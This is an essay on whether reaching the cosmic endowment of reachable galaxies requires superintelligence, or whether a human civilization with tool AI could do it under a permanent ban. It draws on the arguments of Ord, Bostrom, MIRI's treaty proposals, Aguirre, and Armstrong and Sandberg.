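# Does reaching the cosmic endowment require superintelligence, or only human civilization with tool AI?

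## What the cosmic endowment is and what a permanent ban would leave

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. It includes the Sun and its planets, the other stars of the Milky Way, and every galaxy a spacecraft could reach before the expansion of the universe puts that galaxy out of range. Philosophers who write about the long-run future use it to measure what humanity stands to gain or lose, because nearly all the resources that could support future lives are beyond Earth.

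Many researchers and public figures want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, because they think it might kill everyone. Some people think only superintelligent machines could ever settle other galaxies and so reach the cosmic endowment. Others think humans could do it more slowly with tool AI, which answers, predicts or designs on request and does not pursue goals of its own over long periods. This disagreement hardly matters for a fifty-year ban, but it may determine whether humanity keeps most of its possible future under a permanent one, which no later generation ever lifts.

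### How quickly the endowment shrinks

Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group together, so those galaxies will stay within reach. Everything beyond them is receding, and because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today, not even light, will ever reach anything beyond a certain distance. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that distance as 16.5 billion light years and estimated that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* puts the boundary in nearly the same place, at a redshift of 1.69 compared with Ord's 1.8. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of space, and it increases with distance.

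Ord's sphere is the region that light leaving now could reach, so it is an upper limit. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a craft launched now could still get to, is smaller for slower craft. At half the speed of light, its radius halves and its volume falls to an eighth.

Each year of waiting takes about one light year off the radius of Ord's sphere. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost in a year is roughly 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or a little under one part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord's figures for longer delays show that the share lost stays small for a very long time.

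| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

The percentages barely change for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, except in the last row, where the chance ends sooner for slower craft. Ord concluded that there is no real cause to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of ever launching them, or the quality of what people do on arrival by one part in 5 billion.

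All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy driving the acceleration has a constant density. Measurements fit that assumption to within about 10%, but Ord does not treat it as settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, these limits might not apply at all.

### Why delay is cheap and failure is not

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had begun from the same kind of loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Usable energy is running down everywhere, including in stars whose light nobody uses. An advanced civilization could have used that energy to support lives worth living, so each year of delay in settling the stars loses potential lives. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, which counted only biological people in the local supercluster, was over ten trillion potential lives lost for each second of delay. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being,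 might infer that technology should advance as fast as it can.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should put nearly all their effort into reducing existential risk. He defined this as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His reasoning was that galaxies last for billions of years and any policy people can adopt today will shift the date of settlement by only years or decades, whereas a policy that changes the probability of settlement ever happening affects the entire future. He argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

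Bostrom did not show his calculation, but the figure is sound. If the endowment shrank evenly over a billion years, 1% of it would be lost in 10 million years, and galaxies stay reachable for longer than that. On Ord's numbers, losing the first 1% takes 50 million years, so Bostrom's rate looks conservative, at least where receding galaxies are the main loss from waiting. It is even more conservative for a civilization whose survival is in doubt. Suppose the chance of surviving long enough is 50% and a precaution raises it to 51%. That increases the expected value of the future by 2%, which is worth giving up 2% of the galaxies, or waiting about 100 million years.

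Waiting also loses the fuel that stars burn in the meantime, but Ord's analysis suggests that this loss is small too. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole through the hot disk around it gives off 5.7%. A civilization that could use black holes, or anything comparably efficient, would therefore lose little of the energy available to it by letting the stars burn. This assumes that such technology can be built, and Ord grants that the engineering obstacles are real.

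Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", refers to the value lost when expansion is delayed, but later writers mostly use the phrase for the value lost when expansion fails or goes wrong, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry. The distinction matters because Bostrom's main point was that these two losses differ enormously in size.

The argument also depends on Bostrom's assumptions that the future lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy, and that a good thing does not lose value by happening later. He thought the conclusion would hold even if these assumptions were only partly true. It applies less easily if someone cares mainly about people already alive. Speed then matters, because those people will die while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) used a simple model in which people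 have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because of rejuvenation medicine. Building it at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This argument against a ban does not depend on reaching other galaxies, and Bostrom deliberately left out the interests of possible future generations.

Longtermists care about those interests. They hold that effects on the very long-run future, including on people not yet born, matter most in choices like this one. A longtermist can accept a long postponement of superintelligence, because a century's delay loses only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies.

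### What "never" would cost

An outcome can meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk without killing anyone. If a civilization could have settled 20 billion galaxies but settled none, it would have drastically curtailed its potential, even if it stayed peaceful and prosperous for as long as the Earth was habitable. So if reaching the endowment requires superintelligence, a longtermist would consider a permanent ban comparable to extinction. The two would be very different for the people living through them, but both would leave almost nothing of the very long-run future.

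If people with tool AI could also reach the cosmic endowment, but much later, a permanent ban on superintelligence would only delay that. According to Ord's table, a civilization that needed an extra million years could still reach 99.98% of the galaxies now within range.

Most of the difficulty lies between these cases, because a civilization without superintelligence might be both slower and less likely to succeed. Delay would lose little of the endowment, but if going without superintelligence cut the chance of ever settling the galaxies by a single percentage point, that would be at least as bad as 50 million years of delay. How long human engineers would take therefore matters much less than whether they would get there at all, and whether their civilization would survive long enough to try.

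The loss from a permanent ban has to be weighed against the danger of superintelligence itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, puts it above 90% if governments do not intervene, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. The simplest comparison is between building superintelligence soon and never building it, assuming that a superintelligence that does not kill everyone secures the whole endowment. At a 10% risk, a permanent ban is better only if it preserves more than 90% of the endowment's expected value. At a 90% risk, it needs to preserve only more than 10%. Building superintelligence later, once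 it is safer, could be better than either option, which is why longtermists have little objection to a temporary ban.

### Agents, tools and three kinds of ban

Definitions of superintelligence differ, which affects what a ban would cover. MIRI's researchers describe it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Their lower bound is the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. By that standard, AI systems no cleverer than the best people could together count as a superintelligence if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. A ban might then limit how many human-level systems anyone could run, and at what speed.

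An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time to achieve goals. The word doesn't imply desires or feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that keeps working toward a win and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, but can only play chess. A system can thus have either agency or general capability without the other.

People disagree about how far tool AI can go without becoming an agent. MIRI's researchers argue that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because a long project keeps running into surprises and only something that persistently works around them will finish it. If they are right, tools could supply designs and forecasts for a voyage to another star, but people and their institutions would have to provide the persistence.

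A "permanent ban on superintelligence" could accordingly mean at least three different things, and the prospects for settling the galaxies differ under each.

| Ban | What it forbids forever | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Superintelligence | AI agents up to about human level, tool AI, digital minds |
| (b) | Superintelligence and all autonomous, general-purpose AI agents | Tool AI, narrow automatic systems such as autopilots, digital minds |
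| (c) | Everything under (b), and digital minds as well | Tool AI, narrow automatic systems, biological people |

A digital mind is a mind run on a computer, such as an emulation of a human brain. It need not be superintelligent. An emulated person would in one sense be an autonomous general agent running on a machine, so the line between (b) and (c) depends on treating emulations as people and not as AI products. The distinction matters partly because journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans, as Ord observes, but might not be for minds stored as data. It also matters because the number of lives at stake depends heavily on whether minds can run on computers. Bostrom's 2003 estimates with and without digital minds differ by a factor of about ten thousand trillion.

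Ban (b) would also require governments to turn the AI industry away from a product it is building. MIRI's researchers note that the leading AI companies are already trying to make their models pursue goals.

### What current proposals ask for

None of the best-known proposals is designed as a permanent ban, though some could become one. The shortest is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025 and which now has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it as a ban until the technology is safe, but the wording is slightly stricter. The signatories want a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, as well as strong public buy-in. The statement doesn't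 promise that the ban will be lifted once these conditions are met, set a deadline, or specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. It covers only superintelligence, which makes it closest to ban (a).

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the same institute in 2025, goes further. Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than human, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build powerful tools instead. That puts him near ban (b), although in the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he writes of holding AI's general capability at about human level, which sounds more like (a). Either way, he leaves the future open. In another chapter, *Engineering the future*, he hopes that humanity will choose not to let machines supplant it "at least for a while", and he ends by saying that people could still decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees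 and a meaningful global dialogue.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that explicitly postpones superintelligence until it can be developed safely, which they think could take decades. The agreement is also meant to stop AI progress before it produces human-level systems able to automate AI research, so in practice many of the agents that ban (a) would allow could never appear. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would stay legal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the purpose as breathing room, partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Amendments would need consensus on an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so those two governments could end the ban together, but neither could end it alone.

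The proposal that looks most permanent is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty is "of unlimited duration", but its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and the parties would meet every three years to review how the treaty is working. Yudkowsky and Soares say they left out any plan for how AI development might eventually continue because agreement on one would be harder to reach, and that governments could negotiate it separately. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

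Yudkowsky and Soares define AI broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things. Taken literally, that would include a running emulation of a human brain. The treaty would not forbid an emulation just because it meets the definition, since the outright prohibition applies to AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" and to activities that materially advance toward such AI. They concede that the definition may be too broad.

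A conditional ban becomes permanent if its conditions are never met, or if someone with a veto never agrees that they have been. MIRI's researchers think the safety problem could easily take several generations of scientists to solve. Even a thousand-year wait would put only about one 5-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach, provided the wait then ended. Under the draft treaty, it might not end by agreement, because a single vote against changing the main articles defeats the change. One government could therefore keep the ban in place after all the others were satisfied. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such terms don't guarantee permanence, noting that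 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for an unlimited time, and the United States left it in 2019.

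## The view that only superintelligence can reach it

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence also think that never building it would ruin the future. Bostrom told Florence Read of UnHerd (2023) that advanced AI is a kind of portal that humanity must pass through at some point, and that "all the paths to really great futures" lead through machine superintelligence. In a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, he said that never developing superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

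MIRI's leaders held much the same view. Rob Bensinger, who was on MIRI's staff, wrote in June 2022 that they thought "humanity never builds AGI" would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that roughly matches people at most kinds of thinking, so a world that never built it would not have superintelligence either. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay about the UnHerd interview, reprints this statement along with Bensinger's response to Bostrom, in which he named the two worst outcomes as rushing to superintelligence and dying of it, and never building it.

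*Bostrom Goes Unheard* rates never building AGI less harshly, as tragic but far less tragic than everyone dying. If the alternative is never building AGI, it puts the highest acceptable extinction risk from building it above 2% but far below 50%. For someone who cares only about expected long-run value, a limit below 50% means that a world without AGI keeps more than half the value of a good outcome. Bensinger's "nearly all" implies a much larger loss. If never building AGI loses, say, 99% of the future's value, then a gamble with a 90% chance of killing everyone has ten times the expected value of a permanent ban. MIRI's researchers don't recommend that gamble, because they think humanity can wait and build superintelligence later.

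### A ban now and superintelligence later

Bostrom is right that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually. On the website for their book, they answer no to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to make AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require draconian control of what people think and do, and they would consider it a poor choice even if it didn't. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and they reject the idea that society must either race ahead with AI or let civilization fade out on a single planet.

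They describe their preferred way out of the ban in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website. Governments would first shut down frontier AI development. Biotechnology would then produce researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Many of these researchers would spend years or decades on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want, and would then build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is solvable, but not by today's scientists. They are much less sure that the biotechnology would work, and they urge humanity to look for other routes as well.

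Yudkowsky and Soares say that a permanent ban would be undesirable and probably unworkable, so the "unlimited duration" of their draft treaty is better understood as having no fixed end date. None of this commits them to the claim that ships could never reach another galaxy without superintelligence.

Bostrom, on the other hand, fears that a ban could last. In the UnHerd interview he described AI becoming so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it. Surveillance, propaganda and censorship, made more effective by existing AI tools, would then lock that attitude in. He called the result a "permafrost" and thought it unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier. He still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was in 2023. Bensinger thought society was far more likely to do too little than too much. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance of AGI never being built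 at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not especially hard to build and that civilization survives the next few decades. If Bostrom is right about lock-in, people who support a temporary ban could end up with an outcome they themselves regard as catastrophic.

### The argument from stagnation

All of these are statements of a conclusion. The case for it, when someone spells it out, usually has four premises:

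1. Settling other stars is too hard for unaided human minds. People would have to manage self-replicating probes (craft that build copies of themselves from local material), make barren planets habitable and govern societies scattered across interstellar space. A question sent from Earth to even the nearest star system takes more than four years to arrive, and the answer takes as long to come back. Something at the far end must be able to plan and act by itself.
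2. A world without advanced AI stagnates. Abundant energy, greatly extended lifespans and practical starships depend on scientific breakthroughs that people would never achieve alone.
3. A stagnant world stays exposed to everything else that could destroy it, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, ecological collapse and engineered diseases. It might last a long time, but it would never become safe.
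4. Stagnation therefore loses about as much as extinction. Humanity might live for another 100,000 years, about as well as it does now, and then die out without having left the solar system.

The last premise holds if one accepts the longtermist way of counting. A population of eight billion with 80-year lifespans amounts to 100 million lives a year, or ten trillion over 100,000 years. Even by Bostrom's most cautious estimate, delaying the settlement of the stars by one second loses more lives than that.

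The danger from natural disasters supports the argument much less than it seems to. If a disaster capable of ending civilization strikes once in 100,000 years on average, a civilization that needs 10,000 years to reach the stars has about a 90% chance of getting there first. On those figures, the argument depends on humanity never becoming able to leave, however long it lasts.

The argument therefore depends mostly on stagnation, but the reasons people give for expecting human research to stagnate tend to show only that it would take longer. Advanced AI might well do in a decade what would take human scientists thousands of years, but a delay of that length hardly matters to a longtermist. To show that a ban forfeits the endowment, one has to show that human research would stop for good, or slow until it had effectively stopped, before anyone could build a starship. This is an empirical question,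 which a later section takes up.

The first premise also depends heavily on the word "unaided". A ban on superintelligence would leave people with tool AI, which could run simulations, search for new materials and check designs. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a ban lasting several decades would overlap with genetic engineering that makes some people significantly smarter, which none of the three bans set out earlier forbids. An argument that compares superintelligence only with the unaided scientists of the 2020s therefore leaves out much of what a civilization under a ban could do.

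The premises also depend on what "advanced AI" means. The work in the first premise requires agents that can make and carry out plans and understand how their own position in the world affects their chances of success. This takes much less than superintelligence. Under ban (a), which forbids only superintelligence, people could still build agents of about human level and send them to other stars, so the premise gives little reason to oppose that ban. It gives a stronger reason to oppose ban (b), which forbids all autonomous, general-purpose AI agents. Even under ban (b), settlers might send emulated human minds if anyone learned to make them. Only ban (c) rules out both these agents and emulations, leaving the work to biological crews and narrow machines.

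### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call superintelligence necessary may mean that humanity needs superintelligence to reach the cosmic endowment, to survive long enough to reach it, or to make full use of it. Each claim could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

#### Getting there

This is the claim about engineering, and it is the easiest to refute, because one workable way of reaching the stars without superintelligence would disprove it, while proving it would require showing that every such way fails. A full design for a self-replicating probe would be strong evidence against it, if people with tool AI could build the probe and its control system needed no more intelligence than the ban allowed. A working factory on the Moon that made nearly all of its own parts would be stronger evidence, because it would test the step that nobody has carried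 out. A credible plan for a crewed ship would also be enough, provided that the crew could found a settlement able to launch its own ships, since settlers could then repeat the process. Reaching other galaxies would also require craft that kept working for millions of years.

Forecasts that machines will lead the way into space don't support this claim, though they are sometimes offered as evidence for it. Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025) predicts that AI, not flesh-and-blood humans, will found an interstellar civilization. If nobody restricts AI, that could easily come true simply because machines are cheaper to send and harder to destroy. It doesn't follow that people would fail if they had to do the job themselves. The essay also describes a July 2025 conference where the speakers mostly argued about who should go. The physicist Frank Tipler favored leaving space to AI, while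 most other speakers, including the Mars advocate Robert Zubrin, insisted that biological humans had an essential part to play.

#### Surviving until then

People might eventually be able to build starships without superintelligence but destroy themselves first. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects the background level of existential risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear. He thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could help people avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and foresee the consequences of large decisions. He told Read that humanity would be unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years if it put off AI for that long.

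If "unlikely" in that remark means less than an even chance, and the danger stays constant, then the chance of lasting 10,000 years is below one in a thousand, compared with 90% when the only threat is the once-in-100,000-years disaster. So two people could agree about how to build a starship and still disagree about whether a permanent ban loses almost everything, because only one of them expects a major man-made disaster within a few centuries.

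However, civilization would only have to stay safe on Earth until several settlements around different stars could support themselves, not until the last galaxy was settled. After that, no asteroid, eruption or plague on one planet could destroy it. Evidence that the total risk over that period was low, or that people could lower it with better institutions, vaccines and tool AI, would refute the claim that survival requires superintelligence. Showing that natural disasters are rare would not be enough, because Bostrom worries mainly about what people will invent.

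A related argument is that a human civilization without superintelligence might settle many galaxies and then lose them to aliens who could outthink it in every conflict. If intelligent life evolves readily, other species are probably spreading through space or soon will be, and some of them may have superintelligence. The argument depends on guesses about how common intelligent life is, how it behaves and whether an attacker has the advantage over such distances. Even if those guesses are right, humans could be safe for a long time. Intelligent life could perhaps have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner than it did. If a species within 100 million light years had had that head start and had expanded at close to the speed of light, it would already be here. Good evidence that the reachable universe is otherwise empty would remove the worry, as would a convincing reason to think that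 settled star systems are easy to defend.

#### Making full use of it

Humans might reach the endowment and then waste much of it. This concern is probably closest to what Bostrom meant by "really great futures", because in 2014 he argued that a patient, careful and unopposed civilization could settle much of the accessible universe from a far more modest starting point than superintelligence. People can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, so it would be odd if they could discover the best use for billions of galaxies. The best futures may also contain kinds of mind and experience that no human-level mind could design or even recognise as good. A superintelligence might still set up some protections and hand most decisions in such a future back to people.

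If this is the only sense in which superintelligence is necessary, though, a permanent ban would lower the value of what people do with the endowment but would not stop them from reaching it. A civilization that used every galaxy half as well as possible would lose half the value, which is a terrible loss by longtermist standards but well short of "nearly all". This argument supports Bensinger's figure only if even a flourishing human civilization spread over billions of galaxies would be worth just a few percent of what a superintelligence could make of them.

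No experiment could settle this claim by itself, because it depends partly on what is valuable. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, then the big gains come from running minds on computers, and people would refute the claim by learning to do that safely without superintelligence. If the best experiences are out of reach for any mind of roughly human ability, the claim could be true however many people there were. Evidence about human judgment also matters. A civilization that can wait a million years and lose almost nothing has plenty of time to think about what to do with the galaxies. If people's understanding of what makes life good kept improving over long study and debate, they might come close to the best use without superintelligence. Extra time would help much less if their understanding stalled after a few centuries.

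## The view that human civilization is enough

Although Bostrom fears a permanent ban, he has also argued that people could reach the cosmic endowment starting from their current abilities. He made the argument briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on what a machine superintelligence could do. He reasoned that an agent with no rivals only has to start out capable enough to work out how to get the abilities it lacks, and concluded that humanity reached that level long ago.

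### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom calls this mark the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A singleton is a political order that is coordinated enough to act as one and has no outside opponents. Bostrom says it need not be a dictatorship and could be "rambunctiously diverse" or do nothing except uphold certain treaty rules. A wise singleton is patient, and it understands existential risks well enough to give real weight to the very long-term consequences of its actions. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities, facing no intelligent opposition or competition, could settle and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

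Bostrom drew the idea as a graph of capability over time. A species below a certain minimum, perhaps because its population is too small, soon dies out. A wise singleton slightly above that minimum might die out through bad luck, or with good luck it might grow past the sustainability threshold. From there it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reaches an astronomical level. The graph therefore has two attractors, extinction and astronomical capability, which are states that histories tend to end up in and then stay in. Extinction is permanent, and astronomical capability is nearly so if, as Bostrom suggested in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the risk of extinction falls once a civilization has spread over several planets and solar systems.

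Bostrom also explained in that earlier paper why a civilization is unlikely to continue indefinitely without either breaking through or dying out. If there is a 1% chance each century that one of these happens, the chance is 63% over 10,000 years and close to 100% over 100,000 years. He noted a possible exception, a very stable political system that uses surveillance and control of the population to prevent change.

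Bostrom wrote of this threshold that "neither superintelligence nor any other futuristic technology is needed to surmount it". A wise singleton with today's technology and level of intelligence could go slowly, because natural risks are small over the time it would need, and safe precautions could make them smaller. It could put off synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology, machine intelligence and anything else that looked dangerous. Meanwhile it could improve its schools, information technology and ways of making collective decisions, and use them to review its options thoroughly. A review that took 100,000 years would put only about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies out of range, according to Ord's figures.

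Settling other galaxies is far beyond present technology, so Bostrom put it outside humanity's direct reach but within its indirect reach, because people could use the abilities they have to develop the ones they need. He defended the same idea in his 2009 paper, arguing that if a hard project divides into many feasible steps, its difficulty makes it slow but not impossible. People would fail permanently only if the project required something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. Every alternative route would also have to run into a similar obstacle.

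Bostrom even suggests that humans crossed the threshold soon after the species evolved. Twenty thousand years ago, with stone axes, bone tools and fire, they perhaps already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present. He admits that this sounds odd, since nobody in the Paleolithic could have formed a singleton. The fact that humans did survive is weak evidence for the claim, because people alive today were bound to find that their ancestors had survived, whatever the odds were.

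Human achievements over those 20,000 years are better evidence. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, one participant pointed out that changes in human intelligence do not explain the huge growth in human capabilities over that time. The growth came from accumulated culture and knowledge. People with brains much like those of Stone Age hunters built nuclear reactors and space telescopes. This doesn't prove that people with such brains could build a starship, but it counts against any argument that starts from how little one human mind can hold.

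### Humanity is neither a singleton nor wise

Bostrom wrote that what separates humanity from this future is "merely" (the quotation marks are his) that it is not a singleton and is not, in the relevant sense, wise. A wise singleton can avoid man-made disaster by not making anything dangerous until it is ready. Competing governments can't easily do that, because a government that postpones a weapon or a risky line of research has to worry that another one won't. Natural risk is low enough to let a wise singleton take its time, but humanity would also face man-made risk while it waited. Bostrom also assumes that there are no aliens in the way and that the world is not a computer simulation, since either could bring dangers of a different kind.

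A longtermist deciding whether to support a ban needs to know what our civilization would probably do, and Bostrom's threshold describes only what a certain kind of civilization could do. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity under a permanent ban has a 20% chance of becoming a wise singleton, which is certain to reach the endowment, and that humanity otherwise has a 10% chance of reaching it. The overall chance is then 28%, so the ban would forfeit 72% of the endowment's expected value even if Bostrom is completely right about the threshold. On a simple comparison with building superintelligence soon, the ban would be better only if superintelligence had more than a 72% chance of killing everyone.

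A ban might change these odds. A world that could enforce a prohibition everywhere and indefinitely would already be close to the most limited kind of singleton Bostrom describes, because it would be acting as one on an important matter. It could perhaps use the same institutions to control engineered viruses. But a treaty about AI chips doesn't give anyone the power to close a biology laboratory, and a well-coordinated world can still be foolish. The political system that kept the ban in place might also be the rigid, watchful kind that Bostrom named as the exception to his two attractors, and a civilization like that could last a very long time without ever leaving the solar system.

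### Postponing superintelligence or giving it up

Bostrom's wise singleton delays machine intelligence until it has perfected safer technologies, but does not renounce it. After reviewing its options, it may well build a superintelligence and leave the rest to it. When Bostrom describes settlement in the same chapter, the settler is a superintelligent agent that develops self-replicating probes and protects their software from copying errors. In a note, he imagines AIs overseeing the process and raising the first humans at the destination from stored genetic information. His claim that crossing the threshold doesn't require superintelligence is therefore about the starting point, and it leaves open whether getting from there to the cosmic endowment involves superintelligence.

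On this reading, the 2014 argument is consistent with what he has said since. He can think both that people with present abilities could reach the endowment and, as he told Read, that every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence, if he expects those people to build it eventually. His doubt that civilization would stay on track for a thousand years also fits, because it was about the actual world, with its rivalries. He objects to never building superintelligence, but he hasn't rejected delay in itself. His 2026 paper still cites his early argument for accepting very long delays.

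This reconciliation means that defenders of a permanent ban can't claim Bostrom's authority for the view that humanity could do without superintelligence forever, but they can still use much of his reasoning. Natural risks would be just as small, waiting would lose just as little, and a wise singleton could still build up its knowledge step by step. It might even have good reasons to give up a technology permanently. In his next chapter, Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligent singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, and a human singleton could have the same reasons. For instance, the singleton might have made a binding commitment, or it might doubt its own stability and fear what would happen with the technology if it collapsed.

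The defender still needs a reason to think that the permitted technologies would be enough for the voyage. Bostrom's 2009 paper seems to offer one in its Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Interstellar travel is presumably one of these capabilities, and Bostrom adds that people may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route.

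Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Those capabilities presumably include superintelligence as well as starships. If the conjecture has no exceptions, a permanent ban on superintelligence can't coexist with continuing science, because general progress would eventually make superintelligence so easy to build that a tiny effort would succeed. Anyone who expects humanity to reach other galaxies under a permanent ban must therefore assume that the conjecture holds for starships but not for superintelligence. That assumption is consistent, and Bostrom grants that people might never develop some possible technology even though research continues. But the ban would probably have to become stricter as science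 advanced.

### Copying nature and automating work

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, two of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a more direct reason to think the voyage feasible. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), they tried to show that a civilization not far beyond humanity's could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, using about six hours' worth of the Sun's energy for the launch. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens if intelligent life is likely to be common.

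Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, the search for techniques that are compatible with known physics and that human scientists could plausibly develop. They admit that compatibility with physics is much easier to establish than plausibility, and they rely on two assumptions to judge which physically possible techniques are plausible.

Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions. The first is that, over the long term, people will be able to control and reproduce any process that is possible in the natural world. Bacteria and oak trees copy themselves, and brains think, so they treat self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as plausibly available within the next few millennia, "one way or another". The second is that people can automate any task that can be performed, including building new machines and factories. The size of a project is then no longer an insurmountable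 obstacle. With enough time and energy, and equipment that builds more equipment, people could even take a planet apart.

Neither assumption requires superintelligence. Copying nature would give us at most a mind of roughly human ability, because nature has no known example of anything smarter. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that programmed biological cells or modified animal brains could serve instead of a computer. The small replicator they design carries an AI, but they observe that a ship carrying human couples, a database and a factory would also count as a self-replicating probe, though not a very practical one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise calls for an AI capable enough to run the probe but limited in its broader capabilities, so that it does no harm.

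The copying assumption generalizes from past successes, some of which came slowly. Stars have fused hydrogen for billions of years, but Bostrom wrote in 2014 that international projects to control fusion had fallen short of expectations despite massive investment. Such examples show only delay, which a longtermist can tolerate.

A bigger problem is that no known natural thing has crossed from one galaxy to another and reproduced there. Nature provides examples of some of the parts, such as self-copying in bacteria and dormancy in seeds, but combining them in a craft that still works after millions of years would be new engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most of their requirements have alternatives, so the plan could still work if one technique failed. They also argue that a payload able to lie inert on the way to another star could probably do so on the longer trip to another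 galaxy. The plan partly passes Bostrom's test of whether people can try out the parts separately. Engineers could test a replicator on a nearby asteroid, but not a million-year flight at full length before relying on it.

The automation assumption is hard to reconcile with a ban, because people who could automate every task could also automate science, including AI research. Ban (a), which forbids only superintelligence, would allow AI scientists of about human level, but a civilization with fully automated research would be very close to superintelligence. Under ban (b), which also forbids autonomous, general-purpose AI agents, people would have to automate tasks one at a time with narrow systems and do the rest themselves. Using a modified animal brain might not get around ban (b), since a brain that could run a factory on an unfamiliar asteroid would arguably be a general-purpose agent,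 whatever it was made of.

Armstrong and Sandberg also set aside the question of motive, supposing at first that humanity has "a collective burning desire" to colonize the universe. They concede that such a focus on one goal is unlikely, and expect instead that a growing civilization would have spare resources and could use some of them for colonization. One willing group with enough energy could launch the probes, so this requires less cooperation than Bostrom's argument, which depends on nearly everyone holding back dangerous technologies until the world is ready.

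### Tool AI as a lasting substitute

Under ban (b), the answer depends largely on how far tools can replace agents. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that tool AI can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". His tools include passive oracles that answer questions, narrow systems that outdo people at a single task, and general systems of human but not superhuman ability. People could also combine several of these into a highly capable system, even though no component comes close to AGI. He thinks better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because we can give better tools to the human physicists we already have. He says the same about medicine, but admits that curing all diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

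His reasoning about medicine also applies to starships, and in one respect it is stronger there. Delay is a serious drawback when people are dying of diseases that AGI might cure, but it hardly matters when the goal is to reach other galaxies.

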